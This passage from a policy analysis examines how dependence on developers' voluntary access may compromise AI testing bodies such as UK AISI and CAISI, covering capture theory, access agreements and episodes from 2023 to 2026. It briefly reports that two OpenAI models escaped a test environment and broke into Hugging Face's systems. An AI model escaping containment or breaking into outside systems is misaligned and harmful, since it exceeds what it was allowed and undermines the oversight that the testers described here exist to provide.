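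Araujo and colleagues do not measure this effect, and later events don't settle the question. Illinois has required audits of large developers and a House committee has advanced a bill on CAISI, so voluntary testing has not stopped legislators from acting, but they might have acted sooner or gone further without it. A tester's lack of regulatory power probably makes it less useful to developers who want to hinder competitors, but does little to protect its findings from developers' influence.

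*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses capture theory to argue against having a central regulator at all, and adds that capture need not involve corruption. Carpenter and Moss warn against moving too quickly to abolish an agency diagnosed as captured, since a weakly captured one may be worth repairing.

### Cooperation with a third party watching

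*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) argues that the conditions that help an agency and a company cooperate also help the company capture the agency. Their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*, draws on a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies, when those companies belonged to a single industry, when the same inspectors kept dealing with the same companies, and when many inspectors came from the industry. Both AI testers deal with a handful of companies in one industry, often over several generations of models, so they should find it easy to cooperate with those companies but also be at risk of capture.

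Ayres and Braithwaite treat regulation as a repeated game, building on work by John Scholz. In each round the company can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the agency can be flexible or punitive. For example, each side might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each side is therefore tempted to cheat, but cooperation can last if each responds to cheating in kind. With these payoffs, it lasts if both sides value the next round at more than two-thirds as much as the current one.

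Capture makes the agency care about the company's score as well as its own. Punishing a company that cheats raises the agency's score from 0 to 1 and lowers the company's from 5 to 1, so an agency that gives the company's score more than a fifth of the total weight won't punish the cheating. But caring about the company's score also makes the agency less tempted to crack down on a company that is cooperating, and with these numbers the temptation disappears once the weight passes two-fifths. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore think some forms of capture are desirable.

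An AI tester is in a weaker position than the agency in this game, because it can do little to punish a developer beyond publishing its findings or complaining to ministers. *Responsive Regulation* describes a group of Australian agencies as "benign big guns". They had enormous powers, such as closing a business by revoking its licence, and almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that an agency can rely more on friendly persuasion when companies know that severe penalties are available, but they admit that the Australian data could not show whether these agencies achieved more. If they are right, though, an institute without penalties should gain less from a friendly relationship than a regulator would, which is a further problem for Araujo and colleagues' argument.

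Ayres and Braithwaite would bring in a public interest group as a third party to get cooperation without harmful capture. The group would see all the information the agency has, join the agency's negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. In a unionised workplace, for example, elected safety representatives would accompany the inspector, receive the report and be able to take enforcement action if the inspector did not. The agency could still overlook trivial violations, but it would struggle to hide a bad bargain. Companies can capture public interest groups too, so many groups should receive the information, and rivals should be able to replace a group that has grown too close to the industry.

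Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". In *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critic of their book objects that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the public better.

For AI testing, the right to full information would probably help most. Outside scientists who saw every result could tell whether the institute had left an unwelcome one out of its report. But some results could help people build weapons, so the scientists might need security clearance, and the institute could not send those results to many competing groups. Because access is voluntary, a developer could also refuse to provide a model if outsiders would see the results. The right to prosecute would mean little unless developers had a legal duty. Without a law, a government could let outsiders see results and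 attend meetings only if developers agreed.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how companies were influencing American policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Six were with people at American civil society organisations, five with academics and other researchers, four with people at European or British civil society organisations, and two with a current and a former congressional staffer. They approached nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. The six that came up most often were:

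| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby through meetings, dinners and other events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
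| Status | Policymakers defer to technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage, for instance by sponsoring content | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. They were more concerned about weak regulation, or none, than about rules that would shut out competitors. Nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance, and only one interviewee discussed information overload.

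Interviews like these can show which channels well-placed people have noticed, but not how often companies use a channel or how much it changes policy. The interviewer's table may also have prompted some answers, and the sample was small and not random. The American institute was only a few months old at the time, so the experts' views are weak evidence of whether its staff later came to identify with developers. Information management is probably the most important channel for testers, because a developer that provides a model also decides what else to disclose. Wei and colleagues add that companies can capture private evaluators in much the same way as they can government bodies. One interviewee pointed out that AI auditors attend and speak at the same events as the industry.

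*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and looks for them in 100 news articles published around four events, including the AI summits in the UK and South Korea. It identifies 249 cases. The most common were narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing laws, including those on privacy and copyright. One of the researchers, Zeerak Talat, cautioned in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma* that they could not establish a causal relationship. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, such cases are leads to follow up. They suggest that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but not that a testing body has changed its conduct as a result.

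### Influence without intent

Capture and access dependence could both leave a tester reporting few adverse findings and convinced that its job is to help developers. Capture requires companies to knowingly push oversight away from the public interest, while conversion through access dependence requires only that the tester needs access companies may refuse and gradually changes its purpose to keep getting it.

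A tester that wrongly feared losing access could soften its findings even if every developer wanted honest public reports and would never withdraw access over a bad one. No company would have captured the tester in that case. Carpenter and Moss would probably call this bureaucratic drift, one of the alternative explanations they list for regulation that suits an industry.

Conversely, a company could lobby ministers to appoint a friendly director at a tester that has compulsory access to its models. Emails and lobbying records might reveal that, but they would reveal much less about a tester that had censored itself. To detect self-censorship, an investigator would do better to compare how the tester treats companies that can withhold their models with how it treats companies whose models anyone can download.

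## What access agreements and laws allow a tester to demand and publish

How easily a developer can withhold a model depends partly on what it has promised the tester and what the law requires. In the UK and the US these promises are voluntary, and the public has seen only some of them. The British government has published the full text of several broad memoranda with AI companies, but the American government has only described its agreements in press statements.

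### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its "major new models" before and after public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST did not say how long before release the companies had to provide a model, who would decide which models were major, or whether testers would get more access than ordinary customers.

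At the time, California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of very large models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted that developers would face penalties for breaking that law, but not for breaking a voluntary memorandum. It also suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was taking a dig at the bill when he wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level". The governor vetoed the bill a month later. Altman's remark fits the theory that firms volunteer when they fear a law, but it is not enough to show why OpenAI signed.

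By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both agreements. In *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, Axios quoted a spokesperson who said they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Outsiders have neither version of the text, so they cannot tell whether the center now has more access or less.

The center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the same month, and the government disclosed a little more about these. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still be able to explain it without those safeguards, and testers who see only the refusal learn little about that ability. But the center may have no right to insist on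 this practice. For all the public knows, a developer could send only the ordinary version next time without breaking any promise.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across government. If testers run a model on a secure government system, the developer may see less of what they ask it. But officials may have to classify the results, which would prevent publication even if the developer wanted it.

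The American government has not disclosed what any of the five agreements provide on confidentiality, company review before publication or ending the arrangement, so it is unknown whether developers can veto a report. A review clause might let a company remove only trade secrets or block the whole report, and there may be no such clause. The government can also withhold findings for its own reasons, and ABC News did not trace the center's halt in publishing to a developer's request. The August 2026 testing framework does not clarify these terms, because the 132 pages of released records were almost entirely redacted, as *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports.

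Microsoft explains in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it and NIST will jointly develop frameworks, datasets and workflows for testing advanced AI. Microsoft will thus help design tests that the center may later run on Microsoft's models. The company knows how its systems fail in daily use, so its help may well improve the tests. The risk is that it will also know what the center tends to look for. The center could guard against this by keeping a separate set of tests secret from Microsoft.

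Microsoft acknowledges that it, too, depends somewhat on the two institutes. It says the national security expertise needed for such tests is "uniquely held" by them and the agencies they work with.

### The British memoranda

The UK government's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI contain few promises about testing, and neither company promised to hand over a model. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the two sides to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI through UK AISI. Much of the rest concerns public services, scientific research and the supply chain for advanced AI. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which followed five months later, work with UK AISI "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

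Google DeepMind promised more in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), in which it agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The text does not define "priority", which could mean access before release, access ahead of other outside testers, or just quicker help from engineers. This memorandum runs for 36 months, while the other two have no fixed length.

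All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None has terms on models with reduced safeguards, the confidentiality of test results or company review of findings. But each allows for separate binding agreements, which could cover all of these. The memoranda alone therefore do not establish whether the institute is free to publish.

UK AISI and Google DeepMind have a separate research memorandum. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, by Google DeepMind's Isaac and Larter (2025), describes it as broadening the partnership from testing to foundational research. The company will share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two teams will publish together. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* gives a similar outline, but neither source includes the memorandum's text. Co-authors normally have a say over a joint paper,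 but this does not imply that Google DeepMind can block the institute's own reports on its models. Joint research does make the two organisations partners in the ordinary sense.

Even less of the AI Security Institute's 2026 agreement with Microsoft is public. The institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists research topics but states no access terms, and it refers readers to Microsoft's announcement.

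Testers sometimes get more access than any published memorandum provides for. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic worked with both institutes in 2025 to find weaknesses in their safeguards, and refers to "developer-provided deep system access". But a company can withdraw any access beyond what it promised without breaking its agreement.

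The table shows what is public about each agreement. "No term" means the government published the full text and it contains no such provision. "Not public" means outsiders can't tell whether the agreement contains one.

| Agreement | Access before release | Depth of access | Reduced safeguards | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024, later renegotiated | Yes, but notice period not public | "Major new models" | Not public | Not public |
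| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Yes, but notice period not public | Includes classified testing | Common in practice, any right to them not public | Not public |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | No term | Continued research collaboration | No term | No term |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | No term | Possible information sharing | No term | No term |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | No term | "Priority technical access" | No term | Lapses after 36 months |
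| UK AISI with Google DeepMind (research), December 2025 | Not public | Models, data and ideas | Not public | Not public |
| UK AISI with Microsoft, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The British memoranda also combine testing with other things ministers want. Google DeepMind's covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service, a version of its model based on England's national curriculum, and support for automated laboratories. A report that angered the company could therefore put more at risk than access to its next model. In the publication model set out earlier, this would raise v, the value of staying on good terms, at least for the ministry that houses the institute. Under the memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government contracts, but no similar clause keeps the institute's findings from affecting the rest of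 the cooperation.

Some companies also give money. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended, and Microsoft pledged support too. This support doesn't pay for testing, but it is something else a company could later withdraw.

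### Compulsory access in the European Union

The European Union has given its AI Office, part of the European Commission, the legal power that UK AISI and CAISI lack. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, by 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the main powers by article:

- Article 91: demand documents and information.
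- Article 92: evaluate a model and obtain access to it.
- Article 93: order a developer to take corrective measures.
- Article 101: impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In extreme cases, the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

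Under Article 92, the office may evaluate a model only to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer is complying when the information it has collected is not enough. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and must give reasons and a deadline. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can do this before release. But Article 92 does not oblige developers to submit every new model some weeks before launch, which is closer to what the voluntary agreements aim for.

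The EU's AI Office has more power to demand access to a model than to publish what it finds. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, so a developer that must give the office access to its model can still object to what the office publishes.

The AI Office began with requests for information, sending the first formal ones on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, found the office's approach "very cooperative" before enforcement began. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarises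 an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal. The power to demand a model for testing therefore seems largely untried, and nobody can yet say whether it makes a tester bolder.

### Proposals for a legal right in the US and the UK

The US briefly required AI developers to share information with the government. In January 2024, the Biden administration was about to make them report their safety tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Officials would have seen the companies' own results but gained no right to run tests themselves. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later.

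The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would reduce testers' dependence on developers much more. It would require developers of the most powerful models to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that did not comply could not deploy their models. The separate House bill that a committee advanced in June 2026 would establish CAISI in law. That might protect the center from a hostile administration, but permanence alone would not entitle it to demand models.

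American testing was still voluntary in December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The agreement sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company will hire its own auditors, so the pledge adds outside assessors but leaves them dependent on the companies they assess. Uuk notes that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, which may have made a testing law more likely. If developers think it has, the bargaining theory predicts that they will offer more access voluntarily.

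In the UK, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Binding commitments would make the institute less dependent on the companies, and arm's-length status would make it less dependent on ministers. The three memoranda the government published over the next 13 months were all voluntary, and in 2026 the institute still had no power to compel access.

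### Refusal and poor access

A legal right to access works well against outright refusal but much less well against poor access. Suppose a developer must provide a model within ten days. On the tenth day, it gives testers a slow connection to the public version, with all safeguards on and a low limit on the number of questions. It also sends 2,000 pages of documents, with no engineer free to explain them. The testers may learn very little, even though the developer has not refused anything.

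Testers need the developer's help because its engineers know which settings bring out the model's full abilities and which failures they have already seen. Large models also need a lot of computing power, so testers often have to use the developer's servers, where the developer controls the speed and may be able to see the test questions.

Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to provide access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It would be harder to fine a company for merely being unhelpful. Article 92 does not mention model versions with safeguards removed, although its phrase "further appropriate technical means" might cover them.

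The publication model can be used to estimate roughly how much a legal right to access would help. In the first example, the tester faced a 50% risk of losing access worth 10 per round and withheld half of its adverse findings. Now suppose the law guarantees access, but publishing an adverse finding carries a 50% risk that the developer becomes permanently unhelpful, which lowers the value of access from 10 to 6. The tester then stands to lose only 4 per round, so the threshold for publishing falls from 20 to 8 and the tester withholds 20% of its findings. If unhelpful access is worth only 1, the threshold is 18 and the tester withholds 45%, almost as many as without the law. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on the worst access a developer can lawfully give.

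A law could raise the minimum access a tester gets by specifying the model version, the notice period, the number of queries and the documents the developer must supply. The tester also needs enough skilled staff to notice when access is poor, and the European office looks short of them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people, roughly a third the size of UK AISI's technical staff. The open letter to EU leaders said that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs more capacity to check them.

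A right to ask is also of little use to an office that doesn't know what has happened. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The office's enforcement powers were still days from taking effect, but it would not have learned of the incident through them.

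## Access given to and withheld from the UK institute, 2023 to 2026

Developers have kept their promises of access to UK AISI unevenly, and in 2026 the American government intervened as well.

| Date | Episode | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promise early or priority access | The companies |
| April 2024 | Politico reports that only Google DeepMind has given anything close to it | The companies |
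| June to December 2024 | Anthropic and then OpenAI provide models before release | The companies |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before the institute gets it | The company |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without UK testing | Anthropic, probably in line with its government's wishes |
| Early September 2026 | The institute tests OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI |
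| 24 September 2026 | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to hold new models back | The US government |
| 11 October 2026 | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request | The US government, after British lobbying |

### Promises and early refusals

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the first promises of access in June 2023, before the institute existed. At Bletchley Park that November, a larger group of developers made a non-binding agreement that governments should help test models before and after release.

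Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models the month before without giving the UK institute early access, and that OpenAI and Meta were about to release models the institute had not tested. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Company insiders also feared setting a precedent that other countries would follow.

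The companies made these choices themselves, and they seem to have worried mostly about how many governments would want the same access. Politico did not report that any government had asked them to withhold it, or that they were punishing the institute for a finding.

In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models together, which partly addressed Clegg's complaint. The institute tested the models it could get, and in May it published results for models that were already public, without naming them. The government also announced that month that the institute would open an office in San Francisco, close to the developers.

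Access then improved without any new law. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. By December the British and American institutes had jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Labour had been on course to win the July election and had promised binding rules, so the threat of legislation may partly explain the change, as the bargaining theory would suggest. The joint testing arrangement and the institute's growing skill could explain it just as well.

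In December 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI policy, objected that access depended on the companies' goodwill and that the testers had no power to act on what they found. Earlier that year it had argued for giving the UK institute a legal footing. Its criticism was of how the government had designed the UK institute, and did not depend on showing that testers had softened a report. The improvement in access that year does not answer this criticism, because a company could still stop providing access at any time.

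### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The institute's founding plans had covered misuse, loss of control, the security of AI systems and their effects on society. The announcement emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Under the new plans, the institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

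Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with ruling out a topic. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that the new remit left out bias. But the institute continued to test models before release and to study loss of control, so the renaming changed its mission only slightly, if at all.

No public evidence shows that developers asked for the narrower remit. The government published its memorandum with Anthropic on the day it announced the change, so ministers were courting a developer while they narrowed the remit. A company might also prefer a tester that ignores bias, because a prejudiced chatbot is embarrassing. But the institute kept the topics on which a bad result could hurt a developer most, since a finding that a model helps people make a biological weapon is much worse for its maker than a finding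 that it stereotypes nurses.

Politics explains the timing better. President Trump had taken office in January, and his administration disliked both talk of AI safety and work on bias. Three days before Kyle's speech, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. Kyle presented the change as part of the government's plan for economic growth. A minister made and announced the decision, as would be expected if the reasons were political.

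### Google DeepMind's late test

The next dispute involved Google DeepMind, which had been the most cooperative company in 2024. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety document on it some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI was among the outside bodies that had checked the model. According to TIME, however, the company gave UK AISI the model only after releasing it.

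Google had called the March version "experimental". Here, too, the company decided what counted as a release. If a company can give the public a model and call it an experiment, a promise to allow testing before release means less than it appears to. Legislators and campaigners complained, but the institute did not publicly join them. Four months later, Google promised the institute "priority technical access" in its memorandum with the government.

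The episode doesn't show whether that silence was accommodation or the normal reserve of a government office, which leaves public quarrels with companies to ministers.

### Mythos 5.1 and Astra

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had bypassed the institute for the first time. In the same week the institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity capability.

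Not getting access to Mythos 5.1 was a more serious loss for the institute than getting Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Once a company releases a model to the public, the institute can test it as an ordinary customer. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had released the model only to a set of American organisations. Developers are most likely to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, which are the ones a security institute most needs to test.

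It is unclear whether Anthropic or the US government made the decision. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model although it had given access to similar American organisations. This suggests that the company chose, but its own announcement, which Jones quotes, said it was "co-ordinating with the US government" to expand access to more domestic and international partners. The US government had also imposed export controls on the previous generation of the model that summer, so Anthropic had good reason to check before sending the new one abroad.

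OpenAI's conduct shows that there was no complete ban on British testing. But the American government may have cleared OpenAI's model and not Anthropic's, so Anthropic may not have been free to do the same.

The Cabinet Office responded mildly, saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described more alarm in Britain, where people feared that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

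### The White House hold

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

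A senior American official told Politico that the administration made the request because it wanted American systems to be secure before companies shared the models with partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in government networks, so the first country to test it gets a head start on fixing them. The official also said that the policy had applied to "every new frontier model". If so, it may already have applied to Mythos 5.1. In Politico's view, Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far.

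Stan also reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The institute could not overturn the decision itself, so British ministers took the matter up with Washington. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, and it credited lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the result as giving American developers more freedom to offer Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The reversal therefore made British access voluntary again, since companies were allowed to cooperate but not required to.

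Narayan confirmed the news the next day and was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. He was more cautious when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. If Anthropic was already following the request when it launched Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted about 40 days, which is enough time for a developer to release a model and start on the next one.

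A third party, rather than the developer, imposed the hold, for reasons unrelated to how the institute treats companies. None of the reporting links the hold, or Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, to anything the institute had published, including its incident report on Mythos 5. Ministers got the access back, so the institute now depends on them for models as well as money. If its staff became more wary of offending anyone as a result, it was probably the two governments.

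### The directors' letter

Seven weeks after the reversal, the institute's two directors made their most public intervention so far. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published all four pages.

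Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes more of the letter, in which the directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also described how much AI companies already use AI to build new models. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

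The passages that Burnham read out, and those the press quoted, concern the risk and the weakness of current safety methods. They contain no request for a legal right to models or any other power. The figures also show that the institute depends on companies for information as well as models. Only Anthropic knows how much of its research AI is leading, and if a company stopped reporting such figures, the government would have much less warning.

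The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes this letter's statement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. A legitimator would be unlikely to publish this letter, since a customer who had taken government testing as clearance would have to reconsider.

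The letter is limited evidence of independence, though. The quoted warnings apply to the whole industry, so no company has much reason to retaliate. They also match what some developers were saying. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the exchange by the MP who questioned the prime minister, quotes Burnham as saying that people in the labs were themselves worried about the lack of guardrails. Publishing a finding that embarrasses one company just before a launch would take more courage.

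Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. He suggested independent experts might work inside the labs. Liam Byrne asked whether the labs would accept this, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published report. Burnham said his intervention had come partly from conversations with the labs, including Anthropic.

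The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promised a cabinet committee on AI and new international standards, and noted that the Budget had put another £500 million into a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI. It did not announce a right to demand access to models. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered the institute's expertise "to support them with independent evaluation". The institute's own early documents also combined the roles of judge and helper, so this offer is not a sign of a new mission.

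More voluntary promises followed within days. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland.

### Relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should prepare to test fewer models before release. They consider it highly effective, noting that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. But they argue that it can no longer count on privileged access, and that it has plenty to offer without it.

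One of their proposals is that the institute should help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems. Its free testing software, Inspect, is already used by several other national institutes and could become the common standard. The institute could also help the government decide what to require of firms that check AI for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body could then certify those firms. They also propose research that needs no early access to a particular model, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, they think the institute could be an honest broker on such questions.

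This would make the institute less vulnerable, because neither a developer nor the White House can withdraw Inspect. Testers would also have work that nobody could take away, which ought to make it easier to publish an unwelcome result.

The plan to leave early testing to private firms has two weaknesses. First, the firms would also depend on developers for access to models, and a small firm with one large customer has less bargaining power than a national institute. Second, research on other topics cannot replace a test of an unreleased model. Only early testing can find a dangerous ability in time for the developer to fix it before anyone uses the model.

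Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the industry-building role goes beyond the current remit and would need a deliberate political decision. If ministers made that decision because access had become unreliable, dependence on access would have changed the institute's mission without making it either a partner or a legitimator of developers. The claim that dependence leads to deference does not account for the possibility that an organisation without reliable access will move to other work instead.

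### The case for keeping cooperation voluntary

The obvious alternative to voluntary access is to give the institute a legal right to models. Pressure for that was growing before the hold. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

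One argument for keeping access voluntary is that cooperation has achieved a good deal. Within about a year of Politico's report, several leading developers had given the institute early access, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers deep access to their safeguards. A company might be less helpful under a legal order.

Clegg's complaint about jurisdictions also has some merit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries. If all eleven had a legal right to a two-week test and ran their tests one after another, they would delay a release by 22 weeks. They could test at the same time or share results, but each government would have to trust the others with its security questions.

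A newer argument, based on the events of September 2026, is that even a British law might not have guaranteed access to models. If Britain had required developers to provide every frontier model 30 days before release, and the White House had then told Anthropic to hold Mythos 5.1 back, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments. It would very likely have obeyed the US government, which had recently shown that it was willing to use export controls. Britain might then have been able only to fine or sue the company.

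This argument works only against one kind of law. Parliament could instead require a developer to let the institute test a model before selling it in Britain. The Americans could then go first, and the company would break no American rule by waiting. British users would get some models late, or not at all if a company decided the market was not worth the trouble. That might be acceptable for the most dangerous models. But such a law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering it in Britain.

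A law requiring access would have helped more in 2024 and 2025 than in 2026. In the earlier years, developers withheld or delayed access for their own reasons, and a penalty could have changed their minds. In 2026 the obstacle was at least partly a foreign government, and diplomacy removed it. These episodes give some support for compulsory access, but not as a remedy for the 2026 failure.

### What fragile access does to a tester

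The record is strong evidence that the institute depends on access, which is the first link in the claim about mission conversion. But fragile access can make a tester either more or less willing to publish, depending on why the access is fragile.

In the first example of the publication model, the tester ran a 50% risk of losing future access worth 40, and it withheld half of its adverse findings. If there is also a one-in-four chance in every round that a government permanently ends the access, whatever the tester publishes, each future round counts for only 0.6 times as much as the one before (0.8 × 0.75), and future access is worth 15 instead of 40. The threshold for publishing then falls from 20 to 7.5, and the tester withholds about 19% of its adverse findings.

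A tester that may lose access anyway has less reason to accommodate developers by staying quiet. This effect was presumably smaller in 2026 than in the example, because the hold was temporary. It would disappear if the tester could keep the foreign government friendly by saying less, since silence would then protect its access again.

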